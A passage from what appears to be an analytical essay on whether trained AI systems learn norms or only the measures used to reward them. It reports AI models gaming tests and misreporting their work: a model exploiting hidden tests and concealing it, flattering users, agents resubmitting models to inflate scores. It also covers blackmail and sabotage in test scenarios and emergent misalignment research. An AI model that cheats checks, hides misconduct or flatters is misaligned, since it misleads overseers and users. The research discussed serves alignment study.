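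It can also be unclear how much people contributed to a result credited to a model. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list did not know about. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports a dispute over OpenAI's claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion. Two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI also did not publish the prompts behind the 722 manuscripts, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much guidance the model received.

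If mathematicians confirm even a small share of the results as new, trained systems will have found answers that no teacher had. The proofs would still follow from axioms people wrote down, as a defender of the design view could point out, but the same is true of human mathematicians' proofs.

### New answers and new standards

In all these cases, people supplied the test of success. Neither AlphaGo Zero nor Samuel's program could question its aim. A model that produces a Lean proof has met a standard of correctness that Lean's designers built into Lean. Lean does not check whether the formal statement captures the question mathematicians meant to ask, or whether the result is worth having.

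Mathematicians sometimes revise their standards of proof. In the nineteenth century they replaced arguments about infinitely small quantities with arguments based on exact definitions of limits, and came to see some previously accepted proofs as incomplete. Suppose a system had been trained with a checker that applied the earlier standard. It might have discovered many new theorems, but a strict argument would have received no more reward than a loose one. If strict arguments were harder to find, training would have favoured loose ones. The system could have recognised the need for better definitions only if it had a goal besides passing the check, such as avoiding contradictions or understanding why a result holds.

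The October manuscripts illustrate how a proof can be correct without helping anyone understand the subject. Information Age's article quotes a senior colleague of its author, who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A checker that rewards only correctness will score such a proof as highly as one that readers can learn from.

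Most mathematicians learn the standards of proof from their teachers and never change them. So a machine can learn mathematics well without changing those standards, even though the nineteenth-century reformers did change them. But success with a fixed checker is not evidence that a machine can correct its teachers, as those reformers did.

### Ethics without a checker

Ethics has no equivalent of Lean or the final score in Go. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges a similar problem even for writing, where reliable rewards are hard to construct. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on examples from people and used reward for only a few hundred steps, because a model may learn to exploit a less reliable reward.

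If a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a checker can identify the successful attempt so that training can reinforce it. A model could also write 200 answers to a moral question, and one of them might be wiser than anything its teachers would have said. But without a way to recognise that answer, training can't selectively reinforce it. Rewarding the model's most common answer worked in Shao and colleagues' mathematics experiment, presumably because that answer was often right. In ethics, the same method would reinforce the model's most common opinion, even if it was a prejudice.

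Researchers have studied how far a learner can improve on teachers who make mistakes. In the experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a small model labelled examples, sometimes wrongly, and a more capable model learned from those labels. The capable model usually did better than its supervisor, but worse than it would have done with correct labels. The researchers measured how much of this gap the student closed:

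gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, then the supervisor's labels were enough for the student to recover half the gap between 60% and 90%. The student can do this because pretraining has given it concepts that the supervisor lacks, and the labels, though imperfect, show which of those concepts to use.

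How far a student can surpass its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose a supervisor judges 1,000 complaints of unfair treatment and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student cannot predict them, and the best pattern it can find may be to judge every complaint on its merits. It would then disagree with the supervisor in 200 cases and be right in all of them. But suppose the 200 mistakes are all valid complaints by servants, which the supervisor always dismisses. A student that learns "uphold valid complaints, except from servants" will match every label, so training will never correct it.

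*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later supported this result with theory. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student outperforms its teacher by at least the extent to which they disagree. It also finds that a poor teacher limits the student, and that too much training leads the student to copy the teacher's mistakes. The student that learned to dismiss servants' complaints never disagrees with its teacher, so the theorem guarantees it no improvement. Nor can we use the theorem to tell when a disagreement about ethics is an improvement unless we already know that its assumptions hold. The experimenters could measure their students' success only because they had the correct labels. Delphi's makers had only their workers' verdicts, so they would have counted any answer wiser than the workers' as an error.

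### Surpassing a moral teacher

Until 1870, English law generally gave a husband ownership of his wife's wages. Suppose researchers trained a model only on English writing from before 1850 and then rewarded it for agreeing with the judges of the time. To surpass those judges, the model would have to reject the law for sound reasons, since a random error could produce the same verdict. It might argue that a married woman earns her wages just as an unmarried woman does, and that the judges already accept that workers are entitled to their pay. It would also have to apply the same reasoning to other laws that nobody had asked it about, and keep its view when agreeing with the judges earned more reward, unless someone gave it a good reason to change its mind.

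Such a model may only have brought out what was already in its data, which would have included the principle about wages and some women's complaints. But the campaigners who changed the law also relied on principles that their opponents accepted and on testimony that others had ignored. If they went beyond their teachers by seeing what those principles required, a machine could do the same, provided that it gave the neglected testimony some weight.

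We can recognise success in this example because opinion has changed since 1850. It would be much harder to recognise a machine whose judgement was better than people's is today. When its outputs conflicted with their guidelines, its trainers would usually train the disagreement away. To find out whether they had missed something, they would have to consider the machine's reasons and listen to the people its judgement concerned before correcting it.

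## Whether training instils the standard or the measure of it

Trainers who want a system to give true answers have to reward some measure of truth, such as whether an answer matches a key, passes a set of tests or pleases a reader, and hope that true answers usually do so. The judges of 1850 would have taught a model the wrong standard, but a model can also go wrong when its teachers have the right standard in mind, because it learns only from their measure of it. As with the two rules about lying, only cases where the standard and the measure give different results can show which one the model learned.

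### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it to control the economy. People now use the term "Goodhart's law" more broadly to mean that measures become less reliable when someone aims at them.

Suppose half of a model's answers are poor, with a true quality of 3 out of 10, and 49% are careful, with a quality of 7. The remaining 1% are bluffs, which sound authoritative but are wrong, and have a quality of 1. A grader scores the poor and careful answers correctly but gives every bluff a 10. Trainers sample several answers to each question and reinforce the one with the highest score.

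| Answers sampled per question | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

*Invented figures for a grader that scores 99% of answers correctly.*

Choosing from four answers helps, because at least one of them is usually careful. With 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a bluff, and a bluff is chosen whenever it appears. The score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so anyone who watched only the score would think the answers were still improving.

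The harm occurs because some bad answers score higher than the best honest ones and the selection is strong enough to find them. If the grader had given bluffs a 6, choosing from more answers would only have raised the quality. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how strongly one can safely optimise for a measure. A measure that works for a weak system may fail for a stronger one that searches better.

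*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that maximises a proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. As Turner argued, a trained system does not necessarily aim at what its reward favours, so finding out what real systems learn requires experiments.

### Flattery

Approval is a flawed measure of a good answer because people like others to agree with them. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that five AI assistants tended to go along with users' mistaken views, which researchers call sycophancy. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

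On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

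Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that this behaviour contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI had written down the standard, in a section of the Spec against sycophancy, but its training still produced a model that followed the measure. As in Wiener's bottle factory, people's choices produced a result they did not intend. The episode also suggests that people's reactions over time would be a better measure, since those who enjoy a single flattering answer may still dislike an assistant that always flatters them.

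A model can learn to flatter even if nobody prefers flattery. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small model from Google, on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution. The training answers praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the problem. Afterwards the model tended to confirm wrong solutions too. In training, checking a solution and simply agreeing with it had always led to the same verdict.

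The problem persists in newer models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, looked for ways to stop Qwen3.5-2B, another small model, from giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. In two of their runs, the best methods closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

### Passing the test without doing the task

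A system can't flatter a program that runs tests, but it can satisfy the program in other unwanted ways. In June 2026, METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

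METR usually summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol's time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
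| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

*METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.*

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The lowest may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. But the highest is more than 23 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts and differ only in whether passes obtained by cheating count. On these tasks, passing the tests had become a poor measure of doing the work. To separate the honest passes from the others, METR needed an understanding of each task's purpose that the tests did not contain.

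The evaluation does not show what caused the cheating. Training that rewards passing tests would favour it, but METR says that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often models cheat. OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its documentation, according to R&D World. METR also reports that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. A system that hides what it did probably has some representation of what people would object to, so it may have learned to recognise the standard without learning to follow it.

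Writing a norm into a system does not necessarily make it learn the standard rather than the measure. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) designed agents that learn by reward under the supervision of a program that reasons about norms and their exceptions. He found that such agents can game the norms, which he calls norm avoidance. For example, a taxi that may stop on the road only in an emergency could create an emergency in order to stop. It would then have no recorded violations, despite defeating the norm's purpose.

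### How narrow lessons spread

A model that cheats on coding tests may also behave badly in other settings. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

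In control experiments described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code or after training on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. That insecure code was identical to the code that had produced the effect, so the model must have learned something from the context that made writing it harmful or harmless.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared when o3-mini received only a reward for wrong answers, with no examples to copy. A reward is a single number, which is too little information to specify a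 bad character, so Wang and colleagues suspect that it strengthened something already in the model. They found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that seemed to represent bad characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

In these experiments the researchers deliberately taught the models bad behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of models that had learned reward hacking in a more realistic version of its own training. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, the models then began to misbehave in other ways. Human-feedback training removed this misconduct from ordinary conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the spread to other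 misconduct fell by 75–90%. Even without that change, Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real programming tasks, although deception and sabotage of oversight did increase.

Inoculation prompting means describing bad behaviour as permitted, or even requesting it, in the prompts used for training. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for hard-coding, the model cheated less on ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every program it had learned from hard-coded the answer. Another paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that adding a single instruction to all the training examples could limit the side effects of such training.

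Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this and two other remedies remove the problem or hide it. They asked the models ordinary questions, then similar questions that included a cue from the training data.

| Remedy | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% poisonous fish recipes with 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
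| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer must fit a code template |
| Follow insecure code with 10,000 harmless conversations | near 0% | 0.4% when the answer must fit a code template |
| Give an educational reason for the insecure code | near 0% | 7.1% when the user mentions preparing a class |

*Results of Dubiński and colleagues for GPT-4o, except the last row, which is for GPT-4.1.*

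All four models would have passed an ordinary safety test. Inoculation can even create new cues. In one experiment, a model was trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Afterwards it almost never claimed to be Hitler without any such instruction but nearly always did with it. Some versions also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

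Training that resembled commercial practice more closely did less damage. For one model, including written reasoning in the training examples cut misaligned answers under the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports further improvement from adding a small set of clean examples that show the desired behaviour in different contexts.

Other research casts doubt on the phenomenon's stability. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of insecure code with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to restore good behaviour almost at once, but traced much of this to differences in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. These results suggest that narrow training can produce broad changes, but that small details of the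 data affect how large and lasting those changes are.

### What both sides can claim

Defenders of the design view can point to where the bad characters came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the internal features behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. People wrote the stories and other people chose the data, so the model may have learned these villainous characters before anyone trained it to write bad code.

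Those who think machines can learn norms can reply that the model connected insecure code with lying and cruelty, though nobody had labelled them as alike, and that it treated the same code differently when the user had a good reason to ask for it. A system that had learned only which outputs to produce would do neither.

These two claims are compatible, since one is about where a concept came from and the other is about whether the model has it. The results also count against the argument that reward teaches a model only what it gains or loses by following a norm, because reducing the penalty for insecure code would not obviously make a model more favourable to Nazis. They show that the score alone does not determine what a model learns, since it can learn different things from identical outputs in different contexts, but they do not show that the model cares about the difference between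 right and wrong. If context matters in this way, trainers might be able to teach good behaviour more effectively by explaining the reasons for it.

### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant doing the right thing in dilemmas that closely matched the test, but the rate fell only to 15%.

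Next, the researchers generated new answers with an extra instruction to consider matters such as honesty and openness, and removed that instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every example, but it explained why more often. The misconduct rate was about 3% after training on the best set of these answers, and about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers found similar results in several comparisons with equal numbers of examples, so the advantage was not simply due to the amount of data.

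The most impressive result came from training on cases unlike the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. The assistant did not have to act, and its existence was not at stake. This training produced the same improvement as the copied dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, the misconduct rate was 19%.

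By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on copied dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test can make misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general, which is Goodhart's law applied to safety testing. They also tried selecting training answers by their score from the reward model used in Anthropic's human-feedback training. This worked even less well than selecting answers in which the assistant simply did the right thing.

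In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories often described a character's reasons and were not aimed at the test situations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test of models trained on constitutional documents, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

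These gains are good evidence of tracking, because advice and stories differ so much from the test, but they are weaker evidence that the model treats the constitution as its own standard. After training on the documents, one model answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". Anthropic was also testing its own models, in a limited set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it, so explaining reasons to a model may help most where the rewards do not contradict them.

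### Ten failures and a test kept back

Chen and colleagues studied a wider range of faults, though mostly in much smaller models. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce each of ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, overconfidence and reward hacking. For each fault, the agents tried to improve results on three to five tests at once. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed on each test.

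The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each test using a geometric mean, which multiplies the three shares and takes the cube root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is 0. A method that closes 40% on all three scores 40%. The agents therefore gained nothing from better results on some tests if they made no progress on another. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

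Each failure had one further test that the agents never saw. On all ten of these tests, the agents' highest-scoring method improved on the untrained model. The researchers then chose one method for each failure and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains persisted. They also ran audits in which an AI system simulated situations that might lead a model to misbehave, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. These audits are stronger evidence than the unseen tests, because the researchers had used those tests to choose between the leading methods.

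When the agents tried to improve the score on only one test, the gains did not generalise. A model can pass a single test in many ways that have little to do with the standard behind it, but fewer of those ways will also pass several different kinds of test. Training on varied measures therefore seems more likely to instil something closer to the standard, although the measures could all share a flaw.

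The agents sometimes gamed their own measure. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on the audits, compared with 72% for the released model. But here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the audit score itself, so the result is weaker evidence about cases unlike those in the audits.

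Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests are stand-ins for behaviour in real use. They did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which reward hacking might return. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on AI safety could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. That warning applies mainly to work that people find hard to judge. Known failures with established tests are easier to judge, but the tests cover only failures that someone has thought to measure.

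Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results are weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's faults were easy to see, and said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not have in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

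## Whether a system follows a norm or reproduces a pattern

Suppose two email assistants have each handled a thousand private messages without disclosing any. One responds to signs that the sender expected privacy. The other has learned to withhold messages containing the word "confidential", which all thousand happened to contain. Only the first assistant tracks the norm, and their behavior will differ when someone shares a secret without using that word. A third assistant with the same record might also object when its owner tells it to disclose a secret for gain. The norm might govern this assistant, but the objection could also be another learned pattern.

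A sceptic can describe any good behaviour as a pattern, because behaviour regular enough to count as following a norm always forms one. So to settle whether machines follow norms, we need to know what following a norm involves besides producing the right pattern. Philosophers have found this hard to explain even in humans.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew a sceptical problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 57 + 68, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", written ⊕:

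x ⊕ y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both functions. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5.

The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. Her past answers fit both functions, so they cannot determine which one she meant. She may have told herself to count out two heaps and then count them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She is disposed to answer 125, but she is also disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry, some of the answers she is disposed to give are wrong, and they are wrong only because she means plus. Her dispositions determine what she will say, but they don't give her a rule for what she should say.

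The two rules about lying raised a similar difficulty because the learner had limited data, but Kripke's problem would remain even for someone who knew everything about the learner.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on 30% of the possible sums in a form of arithmetic where numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. It learned to do the other sums too. They found that it represented numbers as rotations and combined them, so it had not just memorised answers. Researchers understand this network unusually well, but if one like it got a few sums wrong, nothing in its weights would show that those answers were errors rather than correct values of a slightly different function. We would call them errors because people trained it to add.

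Nothing in the woman's neurons marks an answer as an error either, so the reasoning that might lead a defender of the design view to conclude that the standard belongs to the trainers applies to her brain too. Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that no fact about a person considered alone settles what rule she follows. Other people treat her as adding when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and correct her when they do not. Many philosophers reject this solution, partly because whole communities can be mistaken. If Kripke was right, a machine could qualify as a rule-follower in the same way as a person. If he was wrong, sceptics still need to explain what makes a person a rule-follower before they can claim that machines are not.

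### From trainee to critic

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a category between matching a rule by accident and deliberately obeying it, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. Such behaviour occurs because of its place in a pattern, although the creature that produces it does not have the pattern in mind. A child's early words are an example. She cannot learn a first language by obeying its rules, because she would already need a language to understand them, but her words do not fit the rules by accident either.

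Sellars used the example of a bee's dance, which shows other bees where to find nectar. The bee makes each turn because dances of that form helped earlier colonies to survive. Adults shape a child's speech as evolution shaped the bee's dance. They know that people should call red things "red", so they encourage the child when she does and correct her when she doesn't.

Sellars also distinguished rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but the clock has no duty to do so. Its owner ought to repair it if it doesn't. Similarly, if children ought to call red things "red", the duty at first belongs to their parents, who ought to teach them. The child becomes a full participant when she can think about what ought to be the case and can notice and correct departures from it, whether her own or someone else's, and she can then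 train others.

Following a norm for using a word takes more than giving correct responses, since a parrot can learn to say "red" at the right moments. A child who learns the word also learns that anything red is coloured, that nothing red all over is green, and that she should stop at a red light. Her use of the word is connected to what she sees, infers and does.

Language models fit the early stages of this account fairly well. Raters reward outputs that meet a norm, and those outputs become more common as a result. Dretske and Butlin thought a history of learning could give a state its function in a similar way. The norm therefore helps explain why the model produces the pattern, so it is misleading to say that the model "only" reproduces a pattern.

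It is less clear whether models become critics in Sellars's sense. They already criticise outputs in Constitutional AI, and AI agents have prepared training data for other models. A sceptic can reply that this criticism is just another pattern, because people trained the models to produce it. But a child's first criticisms are also patterns she picked up from adults. On Sellars's account, the test is whether the criticism is connected to the rest of what the system does. For example, a model that criticises other models for overconfidence should also become less confident when its own evidence is weak.

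### Habits and norms in a debating community

Anyone who joins a community has to work out which of its regular behaviours are required. A new employee may notice that everyone submits expenses by Friday and drinks tea, but only the Friday deadline is a rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make this distinction.

In one experiment, a small community of AI agents debates difficult exam questions. Two members, both GPT-5 Nano, follow a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol or writing "drendal" instead of "and". A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, does not know the norm. The members reply only "No response." when it breaks the norm, but share their reasoning when it follows the norm, which helps it answer correctly. Over 50 questions, the newcomer watches at first and then takes part more often. The experiment uses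 48 arbitrary norms, which models are unlikely to know already. The models' weights stay fixed, so the experiment tests whether their earlier training enables them to learn norms from a conversation.

A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when it used a more powerful Claude Sonnet model. It may have failed partly because it was not told there was a norm to look for. Its instructions were only to find constructive ways to restart discussion if others would not engage.

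The researchers then added a second model, which edited the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. They tried four methods.

| Method | What the editing model does | Looks at the newcomer's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites each message to match transcripts of members' debates | No |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm from the transcripts, then edits to fit the description | No |
| Contrastive | Compares members' debates with those in which they refused to engage with the newcomer | Yes |
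| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm to be and how strongly that member enforces it | Yes |

*The methods of Wynn and colleagues.*

The best editing model, Gemma 4 31B, followed the norms 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Inserting a symbol or fixed phrase was much easier (60.8%) than using a word an exact number of times (17.2%). Under Direct Edit, Qwen began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the required word. A system that had grasped the rule "begin with this word" should do about equally well with either word. Wynn and colleagues suggest that the way a model splits words into pieces, or what it happened to see in a particular run, can matter as much as the rule.

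Next, the researchers gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. Systems that followed the norm better also copied these habits more, and many copied them more often than they followed the norm. The methods that looked at failures did somewhat better. In one case the norm required only a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind method inferred that every response must also include a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

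Copying a habit can be sensible when a newcomer is unsure whether it is compulsory. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is, that being excluded for ignoring it would be a loss of 10, and that copying it is a loss of 1. Ignoring the habit then means an average loss of 2, so copying is better. If copying is a loss of 5, ignoring the habit is better. Children seem to respond to this difference. Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschool children copied pointless actions less often when copying left them worse off.

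To test whether models do the same, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as starting with a sonnet. They told the newcomer and the editing model about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every system, and both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers conclude that the models kept copying the habits and ran out of words. This is the most likely explanation, but they infer the copying from the lower scores, and the long messages may also have made the norm harder to find.

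The Direct Edit results are weak evidence of a failure to understand norms, because the model was instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts, and copying habits does that. The Theory of Mind result is stronger evidence, because the model was instructed to find the simplest rule that every member followed, and it still included the habits of individuals.

### Unwritten rules in a simulated café

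*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in a simulated world where six to ten agents move around a café drawn as a grid. A newcomer has to reach a place such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. A hidden norm might require everyone to use the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag, or sit in an area that depends on shirt colour. The simulation never prevents agents from breaking the norm, but a red X appears on the offender for one step. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can learn from its violations.

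The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. After that, its description of the norm can no longer change, and the researchers test it in new episodes, in the café and in another setting such as a bank or library. They design each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes its task without violating the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success elsewhere |
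|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best small open model | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0% | 0% |
| People, best performance on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

*Results of Li and colleagues for 50 norms, or 25 in the case of people.*

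Sol succeeded about 90% of the time when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm. The figure for people shows that the tasks are possible, but it does not measure average human ability because it counts only the best performance on each norm.

Li and colleagues also tested whether Sol could ignore irrelevant habits. They chose eight norms on which it had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight. On one of the others, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the forbidden door. Sol did better than the models in the debates, and its test was harder in one respect, because a habit that everyone shares looks more like a norm than one person's quirk does. But Sol already found these norms easy. When the researchers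 split the final descriptions from Opus 5, the most successful model, into separate rules, 43% of the rules were requirements that did not exist.

The models also learned surprisingly little by watching. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing permitted behaviour. In one episode, Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without getting a red X, but gave up the belief only when it got a red X itself. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience.

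### What training added

Li and colleagues also tried training with reward. They trained two designs of simple network from scratch on each norm for a million steps, giving 10 points for each goal and deducting 20 for each violation and 5 for a collision. Without the penalties, the networks achieved 98–100% of their goals in the café but completed the whole task without a violation in only 7–9% of tests. With the penalties, they completed it without a violation in 8–13% of tests but achieved only 11–16% of their goals. These networks spent more than half their steps waiting.

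In this case the agent did not even learn to weigh the penalty for breaking the norm against the reward. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain from a violation, so the best policy was to complete the task while keeping the norm. The networks instead seem to have learned that moving was risky. An agent that stands still conforms to a rule about doors, but that is no evidence that it is tracking the rule. However, the networks were very simple, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

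The researchers then asked whether a language model could become better at learning norms in general. They divided the 50 norms into 33 for training and 17 for testing, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, separately on each of four families of norms: access, individual procedure, coordination and the allocation of shared resources. They used four training tasks and rewarded correct answers. The table gives the model's accuracy on similar tasks with the test norms, and its success at learning those norms by taking part in the café.

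| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Success in the café |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| Choose the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted, efficient action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's action breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Both choose actions and judge others' actions | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

*Results of Li and colleagues on the 17 held-out norms.*

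Only the combined training appreciably improved success in the café. Each version had 51 tests, so 13.7% means seven successes, compared with two after training to choose the norm and one after training to choose actions. A different set of tests could easily change the size of that lead. All the transfer was also to norms of the same family. For example, a model trained on some rules about doors and seats faced others about doors and seats.

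The combined training fits Sellars's account loosely, because the model learned both to act under a norm and to assess others by it. But the comparison is complicated by another difference, which is that the versions that learned to act or to choose a norm copied successful play by other models before their reward training, while the version that learned only to judge did not. That version may have failed because it never learned to move around the café, and its task completion did not improve. The trained models also still learned almost nothing from watching others, so the combined training does not seem to have fixed the main weakness.

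### Moral performance and moral competence

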